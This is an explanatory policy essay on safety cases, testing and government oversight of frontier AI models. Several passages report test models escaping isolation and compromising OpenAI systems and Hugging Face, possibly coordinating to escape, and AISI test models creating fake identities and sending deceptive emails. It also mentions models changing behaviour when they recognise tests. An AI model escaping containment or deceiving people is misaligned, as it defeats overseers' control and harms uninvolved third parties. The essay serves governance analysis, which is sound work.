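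In the threat model, the developer states who might do what. Here, the developer claims that a criminal with ordinary programming skills could not use the model to break into an electricity company's control network. Security experts divide the attack into five stages, all of which must succeed. The argument covers only this threat, so it would not apply to a skilled government team or a different target.

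Nobody can test the model on a real electricity company, so the developer builds proxy tasks that stand in for the five stages of the attack. The reasoning is that a model able to carry out the real attack would also pass these tasks, so a model that fails them can't carry it out. This works only if the tasks are no harder than the real stages. If a fault makes a task impossible to solve, the model will look safer than it is.

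Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They give the model good tools, plenty of time and many attempts, and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. If a model passed each of an attack's five stages in 30% of attempts, and the stages were independent, it would complete the whole attack in 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of attempts.

**Margin.** Other people may get more out of the model than the testers did, through better prompts, better tools or further training, so the developer sets a limit below the level it considers dangerous. In this example, if users raise the success rate at each stage from 30% to 60%, the whole attack succeeds in 7.8% of attempts, 32 times as often as before. Over 100 independent attempts, a criminal's chance of at least one success would rise from 22% to nearly 100%.

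If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall it, so the margin has to allow for techniques that other people will develop over several years. If the developer hosts the model, it can repeat the tests with the latest tools and withdraw access. In both cases, the conclusion needs an expiry date.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the published cyber template from the viewpoint of safety engineering. One of the template's claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. In the invented example, a reader would need to know why five exercises can represent every route into the network. Failed exercises also cannot show that there is no risk.

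### When the model has the ability

An inability argument no longer holds once the model passes the tests. In August 2026 OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

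OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. So after Astra passed the tests, any safety case had to show that safeguards would hold.

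It is hard to show that safeguards make a frontier model safe. The evidence comes largely from red teams, and their failed attacks do not show how often the safeguards would fail. Safeguards in the company's own service also do nothing if someone steals the model's parameters and runs them elsewhere. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to accept weak cases, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

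OpenAI nevertheless decided to build towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

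A Chinese-language news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders in research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI has a plan ready to pause all the affected runs.
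- The company tracks whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

The dissent report goes further than the MOD's current standard because it makes someone responsible for finding the kind of counter-evidence that was missing from the Nimrod's safety case. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI has also begun giving outside assessors on-site access to check alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

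Companies have no shared standard of evidence for these arguments, so outsiders have none to use when comparing their decisions. In August OpenAI changed its safety practices because of Astra's cyber risks and paused some of its training. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could be right, since they were judging different models.

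### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to use safety cases, but think that most of the published work uses the name and omits much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers write the argument when a model is ready for release. They write that aerospace systems are safe because of decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case for a frontier model should therefore also cover the choice of training data, the training methods, and monitoring until the developer retires the model. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, partly address this complaint because they start with training.

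They also propose a hazard log, which records each known hazard and who is reducing it, and a record of the risk that remains. For example, a developer cannot remove everything about chemical and biological weapons from its training data, so it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and have a named risk owner accept the remaining risk. The risk owner should also know about side effects, such as the model flattering users more. These practices are probably the easiest to copy because they don't depend on the model having one task.

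One weakness of their advice is that training methods have no track record comparable to aviation's. Aviation accepts evidence about development because decades of flights have shown which practices lead to safe aircraft. A model developer could document every decision carefully and still not know which ones affected safety. Feakins and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the field has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

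The other weakness concerns extreme harm. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite, so even a tiny probability of it would dominate everything else in a risk rating. They suggest that the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to it, and the risk owner could never stop reducing the risk unless somebody had first chosen a tolerable probability.

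### Missile ranges and escaped models

Testing a weapon can be dangerous even if nobody ever fields it. On a missile range, engineers work out how far the missile could fly if its guidance failed and clear people from that area. They also commonly fit a separate system that can destroy the missile in flight. A range safety officer who does not answer to the missile's developers decides when to use it.

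In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems in several incidents. In one, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

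eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. About a month later a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

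Some range practices fit these tests well. Reducing a model's safeguards for a test is like fitting a live warhead and calls for the strictest containment. Ranges also settle in advance who can stop a test and what must happen before the next one. AI developers should also make these decisions before a test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, lists the decisions that OpenAI's staff faced during the incident, including what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume work with the same models after a partial fix.

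Engineers can calculate a safe area for a missile because its fuel limits how far it can fly. The comparison fails for a networked model because its reach depends on flaws in the systems around it, including flaws that nobody has found yet. A cyber test measures the ability to find such flaws, so a model that does well in the test is also more likely to escape it. The developer therefore can't estimate how strong the barrier needs to be without knowing the test result.

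The closest equivalent to distance is to have no connection at all. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time it takes to notice the problem, so under the September guidelines a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. However, cutting a model off from the internet makes its setting less realistic, which may make the test easier for it to recognise.

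### The case for transfer

Much of defence assurance doesn't depend on understanding how a system works inside. Testers can sample a language model's output, as they can the drone detector's, without knowing what its parameters mean. Frontier models are also easier to test than military hardware in some ways. Testers can run thousands of identical copies at once, return each to its starting state, and repeat a full set of tests overnight when the supplier releases a new version. For a job like summarising logs, this makes a good test much cheaper than one for an aircraft.

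Supporters can also point out that armed forces have never been able to test for everything they needed to know. They rely on limits to use, monitoring, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that novelty is a poor excuse for ignoring established methods. Even without those methods, someone has to decide whether to release or buy each model.

### Khlaaf's case against

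Khlaaf and Myers West accept defence assurance methods but say that frontier developers are not using them. In their view, safety engineers assess how a particular system could cause harm in a particular use, including when it works as intended, whereas frontier developers assess what a model can do in general and whether people might misuse it. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still misinterpret an intercepted call that an analyst relies on to choose a target.

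They especially criticise borrowed terms. For example, some frontier frameworks use "safety case" to mean a way of setting a target, but a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target set elsewhere. They argue that such language can mislead military officials into approving a system that has only "a veneer of safety". They consider capability tests and red-teaming weak substitutes for TEVV, because neither starts from the requirements of a particular application.

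Khlaaf and Myers West also object that frontier frameworks use words like "catastrophe" without numerical thresholds. Engineers grade conventional safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, from 1–10% of the time at the lowest level to 0.001–0.01% at the highest. Khlaaf and Myers West want the public to deliberate on how much risk is tolerable, and fear that developers are now deciding this themselves. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) similarly see the question of who sets the limits as central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

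In 2025 they wrote that the networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's ability to find previously unknown security flaws. In a separate statement, Khlaaf says generative models fabricate answers, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and that this matters more than human oversight or companies' red lines. By the standard of her own paper, a single accuracy figure for all generative models means little, because accuracy depends on the task.

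They also reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk in defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason to look beyond average error rates, as in the example of the three copies of one model that all miss the same tank, but a weaker reason to drop the comparisons that the MOD allows. Without those comparisons, the army could keep a worse method in service.

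Their central argument, which does not depend on any of this, is that a general test score will not show whether a model is good enough for a particular military job, however capable the model becomes.

### Assuring deployments but not models

One middle position is that buyers can assure a particular deployment of a model, but nobody can assure the model as a whole. This fits the evidence on specification and sampling. The army can state what the log summariser must do, test it on a sample of real logs and check every new version, but it can do none of this for the model as a whole. The general agent falls between the two. The army could divide the agent's work into separate jobs, such as booking transport or searching regulations, and assure them one at a time. Each new job would need its own tests, and the army would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

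The position is less convincing for harm that doesn't come from a chosen use. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them, so assurance that began with deployment would have come too late. Someone who stole a model's parameters would not write an ODD before using them. When a company sells a model to everyone, most customers will never write or test a specification, and some will look for harmful uses.

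Aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, within stated limits. An aircraft maker can use that evidence without repeating all the work, but must still show that the engine works in its own design. Assurance of frontier models could be divided in a similar way. The developer could supply evidence about the model, such as which version it is, where its training data came from, how the company protects the parameters, and which dangerous abilities testers looked for and did not find. An army using the model in a summariser would add its own tests of the summariser.

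The developer's part would be much weaker than an engine certificate, because a model has no equivalent of an engine's few measurable outputs, such as thrust and temperature. Findings that a model lacks an ability also become less reliable as people learn to get more out of it. This matters little for the summariser, because it has no tools and an engineer has the full log. But for an agent with access to the army's networks, a year-old finding that the model could not break into them would be poor evidence.

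## Whether defence-style institutions and powers could govern frontier models

Defence assurance is enforced mostly through the buyer's power to refuse a purchase. An army can refuse to buy a model if it thinks the developer's evidence is out of date. If criminals use the same model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital has no such power because it has no contract with the developer. A government that wants to apply defence-style assurance to models sold to everyone therefore needs another way to enforce it.

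### What a civil regulator would need

Refusing to buy works in defence because a bad purchase mostly hurts the buyer. If the drone detector misses tanks, the army's own soldiers die. Suppose a shipping company saves £10 million a year by using a frontier model, while criminals with their own accounts use it to do £2 billion of damage to other people. If the company stops buying the model, it loses £10 million and prevents almost none of the damage. Only a regulator that can refuse the model on everyone's behalf could prevent it, as aviation regulators do when they ground a type of aircraft. That regulator would also need a specification to judge the model against. An army can write down what it needs from a detector, but no customer's requirements cover the risk to strangers, so a legislature or regulator would have to decide how much of that risk is tolerable.

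Classified test facilities already have a civil counterpart. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July NIST also announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data. That data could serve the same purpose as the images that Pentagon testers keep private.

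Security testers mostly look for threats to the state, so they may miss harms such as bad medical advice. Their tests can also hurt outsiders. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. None of the people they targeted had agreed to take part in a test. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it is now building tighter network controls.

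In the MOD, named duty holders are personally responsible for risk to life, mostly among their own forces. British banks must similarly name senior managers who answer to regulators for parts of the business. Frontier developers have only a voluntary version of this accountability. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

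A board committee normally looks after the company's interests, so it offers outsiders weak protection. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks to Americans would require legal liability and regulation. Liability would make the company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth.

Suppliers can be more open with a military customer because secrecy stops the customer from passing what it learns to their competitors. A civil AI regulator could offer the same protection, as medicines regulators do for trade secrets. But in defence, the officials who read the evidence are responsible for the soldiers who depend on it. If a civil regulator keeps a frontier model's test results secret, the people the model might harm can't check whether the regulator did its job.

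### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US defence establishment a central role in reviewing frontier models. The review covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", a term the order does not define. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not qualify a model for review.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for these capabilities and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A power company might be one, so that it could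 repair its systems before criminals get the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. (The Pentagon's aim of being able to field new models within 30 days of public release is a separate rule.)

The review is voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a weakness, because companies with more to hide have more reason to decline the review.

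On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to the leading companies, which agreed to it, but did not publish the text. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This is good practice because the government tests nearly the same version that customers will get. But testing at that stage is too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, where by OpenAI's account the trouble started in early May, long before any launch review would have begun.

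### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a separate measure to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer.

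Coleman (2026) recounts in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the letter reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic strengthened Fable's filters and agreed to work with officials on protocols. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day, and Mythos returned for some American organisations. In the same period, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, until 9 July.

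This refusal was made on everybody's behalf, and it led to changes within 18 days. But an army that refuses a detector can point to the requirement the detector failed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had become a compulsory licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A later Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and that the department has said potential access does not count as a release. A company might win in court on these grounds, but few would want to keep their main product offline while waiting for a judgment.

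### One official sets the standard and applies it

The NSA director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework because no outside body is responsible for catching technical errors.

Suppose the threshold is solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 47 out of 100. That score falls short, but the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from 37% to 57%. A second team with better tools might also get the same model to solve 60. An outside assessor could point out either problem before the model went on sale as an ordinary one.

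The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres have secure facilities and cyber experts, and they don't depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. Government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since none exist. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. However, those contracts make the centres less independent of the Pentagon, which wants the models, than of the developers.

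Combining the two jobs is less unusual than the criticism suggests, since the FAA both writes airworthiness rules and certifies aircraft under them. But the FAA normally publishes draft rules for comment, and an applicant can find out which requirement it failed. Under the order, developers receive their results only "as appropriate", and Wilson Sonsini sees little room for them to challenge a designation. Publishing the procedure would probably do more to fix this than adding a separate assessor, although only a separate assessor could catch a badly run test.

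The government argues that companies lead in AI, so it should work with them and avoid burdening them. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), new cyber risks require coordinated action, and the aim is to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach and called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction. There is also a good argument for using the NSA, because it knows more about cyberattacks than a new civil regulator could learn in 60 days.

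### Other ways to govern the same models

| Route | Who decides | Legal force | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, on which models are covered | Voluntary | None in the order, but the Commerce Department has separately used export controls |
| September accord | Each company's board, with an outside auditor | "Morally binding" | None announced |
| Purchasing conditions | The agency that buys the model | Binding on its suppliers | Loss of the contract |
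| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Binding on providers that sell in the EU | Fines and limits on market access |
| UK and US government institutes | The institute tests, and the company decides on release | Voluntary agreements | None |
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary in the US Commerce Department | Would be binding, but still in committee | Emergency powers, among others |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The US Energy Department | Would be binding | No sale without testing |

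Purchasing conditions can spread beyond defence because a company normally sells one model to many customers. If the Pentagon demanded better protection for a model's parameters, other customers would benefit too. A rule about how staff use the model might not spread, because the company could apply it only to the military version. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification of AI vendors, which covers only the state's own suppliers, as an example of standards that can shape the wider market. TechTarget suggests that the voluntary review may become an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. The Senate proposal on reporting by large Pentagon suppliers would openly use the Pentagon's purchasing power to influence companies.

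Buyers can use this power to demand either more or fewer limits on a model, though, and the Pentagon used it to demand fewer in its dispute with Anthropic. Their power also weakens as a developer's other sales grow. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million Pentagon contract is worth at most 1% of one year's sales.

Such a company could face larger penalties under the **EU AI Act**. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For the same company, 3% would be $600 million. Before it had these powers, the Commission relied on agreement. On 1 June it confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety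 review he abolished* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, because both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These would be the first known use of the new powers. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, in which case Europe's strongest powers over these models would not apply to these incidents.

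The government institutes have expertise but little power. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that CAISI's reviews do not block releases, though they could affect their timing. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* notes that Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal authority. The UK institute also depends on companies' cooperation. Both resemble a test range whose customers can ignore the results, but companies may show more to a tester that can't punish them.

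**Licensing proposals** differ in what they would license. Some officials had compared the planned American framework to an "FDA for AI", after the US medicines regulator, but the order's text rules that out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to licensing, although compulsory testing is weaker than a licence that requires a pass. Developers above a set computing threshold would have to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

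The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead license "independent verification organisations". According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary would write rules for these organisations and oversee them. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report on models before deployment and report serious incidents, according to supporters quoted by Capitol Releases. Outside planned tests, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls would be a reportable incident if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

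An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI certify the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft stalled over whether to override state laws, Enterprise DNA (2026) reported.

These bills would give the government regular evidence of harm to outsiders, much as defence buyers get evidence of harm from their own units. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants compulsory incident reporting with powers to investigate. Such a system would help even without an agreed pass mark for models.

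### Objections to putting defence in charge

The framework's secrecy has drawn the most criticism. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification lets officials widen or narrow the review without public notice. Defenders can reply that some of the material is dangerous and that a leaked test is useless. These are good reasons to hide test tasks and newly found flaws, but poor reasons to hide the procedure, the definition of a covered model or the number of models reviewed. The Pentagon already draws this distinction in its own testing by publishing Manual 5000.101 while withholding the independent test images.

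A defence agency may also judge a model by what it could do for defence. The NSA collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so a model that finds such flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump signed the memorandum three days after the order.

The reply is that the NSA also defends government systems, and understands the danger of such tools because it uses them. The June letter shows that this administration will restrict a powerful model. But the letter came from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the administration would have treated another company's model the same way. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can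 be seen and questioned". Such an agency could make the decisions and still borrow testers cleared for classified work, as CAISI's agreements allow.

Military systems are also exempt from some civil law. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards. If defence officials approved frontier models, developers might try to use that approval to avoid liability to people their models had harmed.

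This danger is limited for models sold to the general public. A model that civilians also use is not exclusively military, so the European exemption doesn't cover its civilian use. The American legal defence would be hard to use because the company, not the government, normally specifies a commercial model. Congress could settle this by stating in any new law that a security review does not protect a developer from civil claims. Reviewers should also be free to share findings about the civilian version with other regulators. Conner asks whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which could leave European officials to repeat American tests.

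Finally, smaller companies fear that the largest ones will shape the rules. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of firms were present when officials explained the framework, and trusted partners could gain a head start over their competitors. The White House denies picking winners and losers. It could also fairly argue that a threshold based on ability puts most of the burden on the few companies that build the strongest models. The Federation's proposal to publish criteria for trusted partners would address part of the complaint with few drawbacks.

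Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Excluding open-weight models also leaves out strong Chinese ones from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. American officials could hardly make those companies submit to NSA review, but they could download each model on the day of release and test it themselves. The results would at least help defenders prepare.
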